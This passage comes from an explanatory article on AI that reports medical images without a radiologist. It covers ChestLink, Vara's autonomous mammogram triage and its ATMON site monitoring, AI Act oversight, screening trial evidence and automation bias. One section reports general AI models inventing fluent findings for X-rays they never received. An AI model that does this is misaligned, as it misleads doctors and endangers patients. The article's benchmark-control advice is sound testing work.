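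Oxipit said that ChestLink made no "clinically relevant" errors in its pilots, but that result depends on who decides which errors are relevant. The company recommends that a hospital first audit its existing X-rays, then run the software under supervision, and only then let it report alone. Ranschaert says the hospital should then keep monitoring it for performance drift, a change in accuracy caused by new equipment, patients or practice. He also thinks that the doctors who receive these reports need training, and that protocols should specify who validates and signs them, which the CE mark evidently did not settle.

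It is hard to tell how widely hospitals use ChestLink to report alone. Ranschaert says it is already in use globally, but names no hospitals and gives no count of X-rays reported without a radiologist. He also says acceptance varies considerably between European countries, some of which have no rules on autonomous reporting. Until Oxipit or its customers publish usage figures, ChestLink is better evidence of what European device law permits than of what hospitals ordinarily do.

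### What Vara's software may report alone

Vara's product applies the same idea to breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, although Vara says around 97% of examinations are normal. On 2 September 2026 the company announced a CE certificate for what it calls *autonomous triage*. If the software classifies an examination as clearly normal, it can report the result without a radiologist. At least one radiologist reads each of the remaining examinations. The device is in Class IIb under EU law, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk.

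The words "at least one" allow a second reduction in human reading. An earlier certificate allows Vara's software to act as an independent second reader, in place of one of the two radiologists. A programme could in principle combine the two modes, with no radiologist reading the clearly normal examinations and only one reading the others.

The certificate covers organised population screening, in which a programme regularly invites women without symptoms. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* that it does not cover symptomatic patients or diagnostic work. A woman who has found a lump is much more likely to have cancer than one invited for screening. If cancer were ten times as common and the software missed the same share of cases, it would wrongly reassure ten times as many women per thousand examined.

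### How Vara's monitoring system returns a site to radiologists

Vara attributes the certificate largely to ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), a system that watches the software at each screening site.

The first step is to set an *operating point*, the cut-off below which an examination counts as normal. It determines how many cancers the software misses and how many healthy women it refers. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe how this was done in PRAIM, Vara's largest study, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software scored each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious), and they used past German examinations to choose a cut-off that would label about 60% as normal. A lower cut-off would miss fewer cancers but leave more examinations for radiologists.

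A single threshold for every site would be risky because the same software can behave differently on different equipment. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer* reports that a commercial AI flagged three times as many women for recall (further tests) after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment. Recalibrating the AI's threshold reduced the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%.

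In that case the AI began to rate mammograms as too suspicious. With autonomous triage, such a shift would mainly give radiologists more normal examinations to read. A shift in the other direction would be more dangerous, because mammograms showing cancer could fall below the cut-off and no radiologist would see them.

ATMON therefore keeps monitoring after the operating point is set. According to Vara, it tracks changes in mammography hardware, the system's technical health, daily performance signals, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. If these move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full radiologist reading. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) describes this step as automatic, so nobody at the site has to notice a problem first.

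The people responsible for ATMON work for the manufacturer, Vara, whose *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* describes the oversight as "run by us". ATMON adjusts the thresholds and determines when a site must go back to radiologists. The site learns of the findings and decisions in review sessions.

Some of these signals will reveal a problem much sooner than others. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month and detected cancer in about 12 of them. That number could easily vary by chance from 6 to 19, so a site might need many months to notice that the software had begun to miss one or two more cancers each month. The share of examinations that the software labels normal is a faster signal. At the same site, a jump from 57% to 62% would mean about 100 more normal results a month, too many to attribute to chance. But it would show only that something had changed, and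 someone would still have to find out whether the software was now missing cancers.

The monitoring also protects future patients better than past ones. In its press release and a longer post by its chief executive, Jonas Muff, Vara doesn't give figures for the limits that trigger a return to radiologists, or say whether radiologists would then re-read examinations the software had already closed. If a new machine caused errors for two weeks before ATMON detected them, the women screened in those weeks would most need their examinations re-read.

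A site must also have enough radiologists to take the work back. Vara compares autonomous triage to an aircraft's autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when they need to take back control. If the software had been closing 57% of 2,000 monthly examinations, a return to double reading would add about 2,300 readings a month. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload could not do these extra readings without delays.

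### Does ATMON supply the human oversight that the AI Act requires?

Vara claims that ATMON provides the continuous human oversight that the AI Act will require of high-risk systems. The claim has some basis, because under Article 14 manufacturers must enable people to detect anomalies and stop a system, and the article seems to allow supervision without a review of each case.

But Article 14 is about oversight by people, and much of ATMON is software monitoring other software. Vara's staff may well supervise it closely, but the screening site will still have its own duty under Article 26 to assign competent people with the authority to intervene. If those people learn of ATMON's decisions only in later review sessions, they may struggle to show that they oversaw the system while it was reporting.

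The certificate does not settle the matter either, because Vara obtained it under the Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. Vara's product could be exempt from those rules if it is already on sale when they start, but a significant design change would end the exemption, and software of this kind changes often. During PRAIM, which collected data for less than two years, Vara updated the product ten times and replaced its AI models three times.

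### The objection that PRAIM tested a different mode

Vara presents the PRAIM study as important evidence for autonomous triage. The study included 461,818 women, but radiologists still read the examinations that the software had labelled normal. Constantin therefore objects that Vara's main study tested a different mode from the one the company now sells.

The objection is correct, but PRAIM is still relevant. Radiologists read the examinations that the software labelled normal, so the study gives some idea of what they would have missed otherwise. They found 45 cancers among 262,055 of these examinations, or about one in 5,800. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated how the programme would have performed if the software had closed all of these examinations, a scenario they call "fictitious".

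That calculation can't show how autonomous triage works in practice. It counts only cancers that radiologists noticed, so it omits those that both they and the software missed. It also can't show how radiologists' reading changes when the software removes the easy cases and nearly every remaining examination is doubtful. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive, and Bunk, the study's second author, is Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer. An independent trial of the certified mode would therefore be especially useful.

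In a Spanish trial of about 31,000 women, software closed roughly 70% of examinations without a radiologist, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). No peer-reviewed study has yet evaluated Vara's autonomous triage in live use, according to the trade publication RT Medical.

Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the mode immediately. It says the product is available across Europe but any rollout depends on national guidelines. In Germany, its largest market, a binding guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, so the programme would presumably have to change that rule first. Vara puts its share of German screening at over 50% in the press release and over 60% in its longer post, but these figures cover all uses of its software and do not show how many women, if any, have received a result that no radiologist checked.

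### What the authorised systems have in common

Each of these systems has a limited task. IDx-DR checks for one disease above a set severity, and the tuberculosis software identifies who needs a laboratory test. Vara's software separates clearly normal mammograms from the rest. ChestLink has the broadest task, because calling a chest X-ray normal means ruling out many diseases.

They also send uncertain cases to a person or for another test. This is fairly safe, since an unnecessary referral takes time and causes worry but does not hide a disease. However, it does not catch mistakes the software makes with high confidence. If the software wrongly classifies a mammogram as normal with high confidence, the woman gets the same report as women whose mammograms are normal.

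Each system is meant for a defined group of people. This restriction keeps out unusual images and also limits how much disease the software can miss. Excluding people with symptoms is therefore an important safeguard for both IDx-DR and Vara's autonomous triage, and a hospital could not assume that either system would be safe in a specialist clinic.

The systems differ in what happens after a miss. If IDx-DR misses a patient's retinopathy, the patient should have another test in a year. If a system misses a cancer on a screening mammogram, the programme will invite the woman for another, usually two years later. But if ChestLink misses an abnormality on the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough, no repeat X-ray is scheduled, and there may be no further check unless her symptoms persist and her doctor investigates.

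These systems also differ in what the software replaces. IDx-DR and the tuberculosis programs mostly bring testing to places where nobody was available to read the images. ChestLink and Vara's software take over readings that radiologists do now. A mistake by IDx-DR may leave a patient no worse off than if she had never been tested, but a mistake by Vara's software could deprive a woman of a diagnosis that two radiologists would have made. The older authorisations are therefore only a partial precedent for the newer ones, which need evidence that patients do at least as well without a human reader.

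### Has the United States authorised anything similar in radiology?

As of early October 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any AI to issue a final report on an X-ray, mammogram, CT scan or MRI scan without a physician. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the eye, so it belongs to ophthalmology rather than radiology. A manufacturer that wanted its radiology AI to work without a clinician would need authorisation for a new intended use.

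RT Medical reports that the FDA has never cleared an autonomous system for mammography and that Vara's is not available in the United States. Vara's system would also save American clinics less work. One radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram there, so each examination the system closed would save one reading, compared with two in most European programmes.

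## How well does AI read scans alone, compared with radiologists?

In large breast-screening studies, radiologists working with AI have found at least as many cancers as two radiologists without it. But in most of these studies a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the results can't show what happens when only AI reads one. The best evidence on that comes from counting the cancers that radiologists found in examinations the software would have cleared on its own.

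| Study | Design | What the AI did | Who read the mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's NHS study (UK) | Comparison with the original readings | Read alone | The original NHS readers |
| ScreenTrustCAD (Sweden) | Several reading methods on the same women | Replaced one of two readers | One radiologist |
| MASAI (Sweden) | Randomised trial | Assisted, and determined whether one or two people read | One or two radiologists |
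| PRAIM (Germany) | Observational study | Assisted | Two radiologists |
| Danish programme | Before and after AI | Assisted | Radiologists |
| AITIC (Spain) | Two reading methods on the same women | Closed low-risk examinations and assisted with the rest | Two radiologists, for the rest only |

### AI alone on past mammograms

The simplest way to test AI alone is to run it on old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known. Researchers often report the result as an *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

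AI tends to beat radiologists in reader studies, where radiologists interpret a prepared set of images. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, gives a pooled AUC of 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for radiologists on standard mammograms. But when researchers compared AI with the original readings of mammograms from consecutive women in screening programmes, it only matched the radiologists. This second comparison is more informative, because prepared sets usually contain far more cancers than ordinary screening and the answers don't affect any patient's care.

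Results vary between screening programmes. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that, in German screening data, an earlier AI system working alone found 84.6% of cancers, compared with about 87% for the average radiologist. Google's more recent NHS study, which involved more than 175,000 women according to ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* (2026), was more favourable to AI. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, the developer's own account, reports that the AI had higher sensitivity than the first human reader without losing specificity. It also flagged 25% of the interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) that both readers had missed. The sensitivity and specificity results compare the AI with one reader, whereas the NHS uses two.

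It is also uncertain how many of these cancers doctors would have confirmed at the time. The AI flagged old mammograms, and nobody used its scores to recall the women for further tests.

An average across studies is a poor guide to how well AI will perform at a particular hospital. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports a pooled AUC of about 0.89 for AI alone, but the prediction interval, the range in which a new setting's result would probably fall, runs from 0.73 to 0.96. AUC also averages performance across all possible cut-offs, so two programs with the same AUC can differ in how many cancers they give very low scores, which is what matters for software that closes examinations.

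### ScreenTrustCAD: one radiologist and AI instead of two radiologists

ScreenTrustCAD included about 55,000 women, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. AI and radiologists assessed the same mammograms, so the investigators could compare several combinations of readers.

According to Eisemann and colleagues' summary of the trial, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The confidence interval for the increase in cancers found ran from 0% to 9%, so the result is better evidence that replacing the second radiologist with AI did no harm than that it helped.

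*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the investigators also tried AI alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. If the AI's score passed a set level, the examination went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. At the conference, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. This use of AI is much less risky than letting software close examinations on its own, because the software could flag an examination but could not dismiss a radiologist's suspicion.

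### MASAI: AI decides how many radiologists read

MASAI is the strongest study of AI in breast screening because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

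Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate alone does not show that screening has improved. The investigators therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports interval cancers in 82 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000).

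The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The investigators had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, and the upper end of the interval fell just under that limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

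The gain in sensitivity looks larger than the benefit to women so far. Screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 64 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have become dangerous. Longer follow-up would help show how many there were of each kind.

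MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two radiologists for most mammograms, but not that AI can safely read them without a radiologist.

### PRAIM and the Danish programme: AI in ordinary use

PRAIM was much larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. Its 119 radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer for each examination. The viewer tagged unsuspicious examinations as normal and showed a "safety net" alert if a radiologist called an examination normal that the software had classified as highly suspicious.

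The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6%. Recall rates were similar. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

Much of the measured gain depends on a statistical correction. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. This moved cancers into the comparison group and made AI look worse than it was. Without the correction, the cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it. The correction is reasonable and several checks supported it, but it is less reliable than randomisation.

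Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for 0.6 of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women. These abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts and sometimes never become invasive. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so it can't show how many women benefited from the additional diagnoses.

In Denmark, breast cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the screening programme introduced AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists had a third less reading to do. But any other changes between the two periods, such as new equipment or staff, could account for part of the improvement.

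### AITIC: what happens when nobody reads the low-risk examinations?

The Spanish AITIC trial came closer to testing AI alone. It included 31,301 women in Córdoba, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, examinations scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

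The trial applied both strategies to every woman, so no one had to rely on a mammogram that no radiologist had read. This also showed which women with cancer the software would have cleared.

The AI strategy closed 19,917 examinations, or 63.6% (less than the 70% mentioned earlier). It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 under the standard strategy. It also recalled about 220 more women (5.5% instead of 4.8%). Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the recall rate was "noninferior". OncoDaily says it was not, which must be right if the trial's limit was a 5% relative increase, because the actual increase was almost 15%.

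Radiologists using the standard strategy found 11 cancers in examinations that the software closed. The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that the standard strategy found, including these 11, but it found 54 that the standard strategy missed. All 54 were in examinations that radiologists read with AI support. If radiologists had also read the closed examinations, they would presumably have found most of the 11. The better overall detection therefore shows that AI support on suspicious cases can outweigh the loss from closing other examinations, but not that closing them is harmless.

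The case for closing these examinations is that it saves radiologists time. Under the standard strategy, radiologists read the closed examinations 39,834 times and found 11 cancers, or one for every 3,600 readings. Under the AI strategy, they found one cancer for every 100 readings.

Eisemann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they calculated what PRAIM's results would have been if radiologists had not read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The gain in detection would have fallen from 17.6% to 16.7%, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower than without AI.

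Two retrospective studies also support closing low-scoring examinations. In 2020 Dembrower and colleagues simulated this with mammograms from 547 Swedish women with cancer and 6,817 without. They concluded that software could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have found, according to *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*. A more recent Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations had slightly less favourable results. Its strategy would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening, according to Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. The equivalent share of cancers missed in AITIC was 5.6% (11 of 198).

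### A worked example: 60,000 unread mammograms

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and about 600 of them have breast cancer. AI alone clears the 60,000 examinations with the lowest scores. Three in every 10,000 of those women have cancer, so 18 women with cancer are told that their mammogram is normal.

Radiologists miss cancers too, so requiring one might not have caught all 18. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that dense breast tissue can hide a tumour and that some tumours show only minor signs at first. If two radiologists would have found 12 of the 18 cancers, removing them would account for 12 of the missed diagnoses. The other six women would have had a false all-clear either way.

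AI's results should therefore be compared with the number of cancers that human readers would have found in the same 60,000 examinations. PRAIM and AITIC give some idea of that number.

| Low-risk examinations | Cancers that radiologists found | Same rate applied to 60,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| PRAIM, neither radiologist used the AI viewer | 25 in 107,164 | 14 |
| PRAIM, at least one radiologist used it | 20 in 154,891 | 8 |
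| AITIC, radiologists without AI | 11 in 19,917 | 33 |

The lower rate among PRAIM's AI users might mean that the "normal" tag made them less careful, or it could reflect chance or differences between the women in each group. Either way, 14 is the better estimate of what PRAIM's radiologists could find without AI, though some of the radiologists behind that figure may also have seen the tag in the worklist before they opened the examination.

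AITIC's rate is more than twice PRAIM's, and the type of scan explains much of the difference. Of the 11 cancers in examinations that AITIC's software closed, nine were in tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-rays from several angles into thin slices. Based on the share of each type that the software closed, the rate works out at about two cancers per 10,000 closed standard mammograms and ten per 10,000 closed tomosynthesis examinations. These rates are very uncertain because they rest on only two and nine cancers. But a programme using tomosynthesis could not safely assume that PRAIM's rate would apply to it.

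The figure of 18 also depends on which cancers researchers counted. If "three in 10,000" includes cancers that appeared later, radiologists would have found only some of the 18. If it includes only cancers that radiologists found, as in PRAIM and AITIC, all 18 would be missed without radiologists.

Human reading also has drawbacks. At the rates in PRAIM's comparison group, radiologists reading the 60,000 examinations would recall about 650 women to find the 14 cancers. The other 636 would have further tests, sometimes including a biopsy, that find no cancer. Reading each examination twice, at PRAIM's average of 39 seconds for examinations tagged as normal, would take about 1,300 hours.

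A programme could perhaps find more than 14 cancers by spending those hours on suspicious mammograms or on shortening the wait for biopsies. That argument holds only if the programme spends the hours that way. If the hospital employs fewer radiologists instead, it saves money but the 14 women don't benefit.

### Where does "wrong 3 times out of 10,000" come from?

The rate in the example matches a claim by David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network. At a Crain's New York Business panel in New York on 25 March 2026, he said that a negative result from breast-screening AI is "wrong only about 3 times out of 10,000" for women who are not considered high risk. He also called the technology better than human beings.

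Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace radiologists with AI* quotes the figure without naming a study, a product or a number of patients behind it, as does Nurse.org's *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. The figure is therefore untraced, though it may have a real source. It probably does not come from American mammograms read by AI alone, because federal law requires a physician to interpret mammograms.

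The number is plausible if it refers to cancers that radiologists would find among low-scoring mammograms, because it falls between the rates in PRAIM (about two per 10,000) and AITIC (five to six).

Lubarsky's figure of three per 10,000 is much less plausible as the share of all women with a negative result who turn out to have cancer. In MASAI's control group, where two radiologists read every mammogram, about 18 women per 10,000 had an interval cancer within two years. With AI support, the figure was between 15 and 16. Both rates are several times higher than Lubarsky's. His figure might still be right for a shorter follow-up or a lower-risk group, but "not considered high risk" could mean a low AI score or no family history of breast cancer, and these are very different groups.

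Even an accurate figure would not show that AI was better than radiologists, because Lubarsky gave no matching figure for them, and any reader's error rate looks low when disease is rare.

### Chest X-rays: which abnormalities does the software miss?

The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* pools studies of software that separates normal chest X-rays from the rest. On average, the software could clear 42.3% of X-rays without a radiologist, and in a study of more than half a million X-rays it could clear 54.8%. The share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across all the studies, mainly because some covered the general population and others patients who were likely to be ill.

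The software's average sensitivity was 97.8%. The review gives a range of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists, depending on their experience and the disease. The two sets of figures come from different studies with different images, so they don't show that the software would outperform a radiologist in the same hospital. A program can also achieve high sensitivity by sending every doubtful X-ray to a person. Similarly, a radiologist who called half of all X-rays suspicious would miss very little, but her reports would not help the referring doctor much.

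Missing a collapsed lung, which can kill a patient within hours, also lowers sensitivity by the same amount as missing a scar. A program with 98% sensitivity could be safe if it mostly missed scars, but dangerous if it mostly missed small tumours, which are harder to see than a large pneumonia. A hospital needs separate figures for urgent findings, possible cancers and minor abnormalities before it lets software sign off X-rays without a radiologist.

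Measuring accurately how well software detects cancer requires very large studies. At the rate of lung cancer in LungIMPACT, a study of 1,000 X-rays would include only about six cases. Software that misses 39% of lung cancers would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging all six, so flagging them all would be weak evidence that a program was safe.

Radiologists also disagree about what a chest X-ray is for. Klenske reported that at the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting, Warren Gefter of Penn Medicine argued that AI lacks the contextual understanding to interpret complex cases. Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania replied that doctors now use most chest X-rays to manage known conditions, for example to check the position of a feeding tube. He said this does not require a radiologist.

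Both could be right about different patients. Checking a tube is a narrow task with a clear answer, whereas a general practitioner who refers a patient with a cough wants to know about any abnormality. Evidence that software can check tubes would not justify using it to read that patient's scan.

### Where the accuracy figures may not apply

**Other findings.** Like the tuberculosis software, a breast-screening program looks for one disease. The trials above counted breast cancers, so they can't show how often other problems, such as a damaged implant, would be missed if no radiologist read the mammograms.

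**History and earlier images.** Radiologists compare a new scan with old ones because a change can be more suspicious than the shape itself. In the Norwegian study, however, giving the AI software earlier scans did not significantly change its AUC of 0.93. That is reassuring for breast screening, where the women have no symptoms and the task is always to look for signs of cancer. It is less relevant to chest X-rays, where the same shadow may suggest an infection in a patient with a fever but cancer in a long-term smoker who has lost weight.

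**Different scanners.** PRAIM used equipment from five manufacturers, so its results apply more widely. All the mammograms in the 2020 Swedish simulation came from Hologic machines, according to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*. DenseBreast-info warns that some products have been validated only on standard mammograms and not on tomosynthesis. The cancers missed in AITIC suggest that the type of mammogram matters.

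In PRAIM, detection was higher with AI in every group by age, breast density and screening history, but the results for women with dense breasts and first-time attenders were too imprecise to rule out that AI made no difference. Accuracy may vary between countries. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System* reports that a program trained abroad found 100 of 127 cancers (78.7%) in a Japanese test of only 338 patients. The investigators considered this performance comparable to that of expert radiologists. A hospital elsewhere would still need to check the software on its own patients.

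**Rare diseases.** Even very large studies contain few examples of a rare cancer. A type that affected one woman in 100,000 would appear only four or five times in PRAIM, and the software could miss every case without noticeably lowering its overall sensitivity. Radiologists may miss rare cancers too, but they can recognise that an image looks strange without knowing what it shows. Software can imitate this by referring unfamiliar images to a person, but only if it detects that they are unfamiliar.

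### General AI models are a different kind of reader

All the results above come from programs that were each built and tested for one type of examination. General models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can accept almost any image and answer questions about it or write a report. The breast-screening trials are not evidence of how well general models read scans, just as a good result for Transpara would not justify using it on a brain scan.

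Stanford researchers reported in 2026 that leading models can describe findings on X-rays they never received, according to Nurse.org. The researchers called this an "AI mirage". In the most extreme case, a model got the top score on a chest X-ray test without access to the images.

A model can answer questions about a scan without using the image if the text contains enough clues. If a question mentions a heavy smoker who is coughing blood and offers "lung mass" as an answer, the model can guess correctly from those details. It may also have learned which answers are common in such tests. A high score then measures medical knowledge and test-taking skill rather than the ability to read an X-ray.

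Given this result, researchers should also run each benchmark without the images, and again with images from the wrong patients, as controls. If the score barely changes, the test doesn't measure how well the model reads scans. The result doesn't prove that general models can't read images. A model might use an X-ray when it has one and invent findings only when it doesn't, and newer models might avoid the problem.

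Narrow programs have a similar weakness, because they can learn to rely on irrelevant features of an image, such as a marker that one hospital places on its X-rays. Testing them in other hospitals can expose this. However, they do not write a persuasive account of a missing image. If a hospital's software failed to send an X-ray to a general model, the model might still return a fluent report of a normal chest, and the doctor who received it could not tell from the text that the image was missing.

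## Do people who check AI output catch its errors?

People who check AI output catch some of its errors, but often fewer than they would find by reading the same images without AI. They also reject some correct results. A compulsory check therefore reduces missed disease only if the checkers find more cases that the AI missed than they wrongly dismiss among those it flagged.

### When does a check reduce missed disease?

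Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the software flags 95 of them. A radiologist then checks every result. She may find some of the five the software missed, but she may also dismiss some of the 95 correct flags. The table compares two radiologists, using invented figures.

| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of AI misses that she catches | 40% | 60% |
| Share of correct alarms that she overrules | 3% | 1% |
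| AI misses that remain | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Correct alarms lost | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| Patients missed after the check | 5.85 | 2.95 |

Without a check, the AI would miss five patients. The weaker checker finds two of them but dismisses almost three others whom the AI had correctly flagged, so the number missed rises to 5.85. With the stronger checker, the number missed falls to 2.95.

More generally, let *s* be the software's sensitivity, *c* the share of its misses that the checker catches, and *o* the share of its correct alarms that she overrules. The share of diseased patients missed after the check is:

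(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) + *s* × *o*

A radiologist's check reduces misses only if *s* × *o* is smaller than (1 − *s*) × *c*, where *s* is the software's sensitivity, *o* is the share of its correct alarms she overrules, and *c* is the share of its misses she catches. If the software has a sensitivity of 95% and she catches 40% of its misses, the check reduces misses only if she overrules fewer than 2.1% of its correct alarms. If sensitivity rises to 99%, the limit falls to 0.4%. A check that reduces misses today could therefore increase them after a software update, even if the radiologist is as good as before.

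The formula leaves out healthy patients. A radiologist who dismisses false alarms spares people further tests and sometimes a biopsy, and a hospital might accept slightly more missed disease in return.

In a French experiment, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, with a first reader's marks on them (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 2026). The first reader was either a commercial AI program, whose maker employs Tardy, or one of five other radiologists. Across all the readings, the checkers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%) and dismissed 13 of the 316 that the first reader had marked (4%).

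These rates are close to the weaker checker's, yet the number of missed cancers fell from 52 to 45. The check helped because the first readers found only about 86% of the cancers, which left many for the checkers to find. If the first reader had found 95%, the same checkers would have raised the number of misses from five per 100 cancers to about seven. This assumes the checkers would treat a more accurate first reader the same way, but they might overrule it less often and also catch fewer of its misses.

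### How often do people accept a wrong result?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, makes people catch fewer of its errors. The best-known test of this in radiology is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), 27 radiologists in the experiment read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

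| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experience helped less when the AI wrongly downgraded a finding, the kind of error that matters most for missed cancer. Radiologists at every level of experience were equally likely to follow those suggestions, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*.

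These percentages probably overstate the problem in ordinary practice. The researchers made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer, since two neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step. The study compared how the radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how they would have done with none.

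In an eye-tracking study summarised by Sánchez, ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and contained an unusually high share of AI errors. But if the pattern holds, legislators who judge the value of a human check by how well radiologists read without AI will overestimate it.

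*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong prompts from earlier computer-aided detection software made readers miss cancers they had caught on their own. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, in cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians diagnosed 63% correctly without it and 53% with it.

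False alarms also sway people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only seven of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way, so experience seems to have protected them, although 30 readings per group is a small number.

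A trial in lung pathology, where specialists diagnose disease from tissue samples, had much more reassuring results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared the same readers' diagnoses with and without AI. In 32 observations (0.6%), readers were right without AI but wrong with it. They had adopted a wrong answer from the AI in only 12 of these (0.2% of all observations). Overall, AI made readers considerably more accurate.

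However, these percentages are shares of all observations, including those in which the AI made no error for readers to catch. A program that is wrong once in 100 cases can worsen at most 1% of readers' diagnoses, even if they always follow it. The trial shows that accurate AI helped readers far more often than it misled them, but not that they would notice most of its mistakes.

### How often do people overrule a correct result?

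Some radiologists instead trust AI too little. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with AI predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Many of the radiologists gave their own predictions too much weight and the AI's too little, which economists call *automation neglect*. For example, a radiologist who thinks a shadow is harmless may barely change her mind when a program with a better record rates it as probable cancer.

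Automation neglect and automation bias can both occur. Radiologists in the Agarwal experiment saw probabilities from the AI, while those in the Dratsch experiment saw a definite category, which may be easier to accept without further thought. The same radiologist might also follow the software on a difficult image and ignore it when she feels sure.

The drawback of overruling AI is clearest in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a study of 50,000 women from two NHS screening centres. The study replaced the second human reader with AI from Google, which employs several of the authors. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, a pair of readers decided whether to recall the woman. At one centre, a pair also reviewed cases where the AI and the first reader had both recommended recall. The study used old mammograms,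 so these decisions affected nobody's care.

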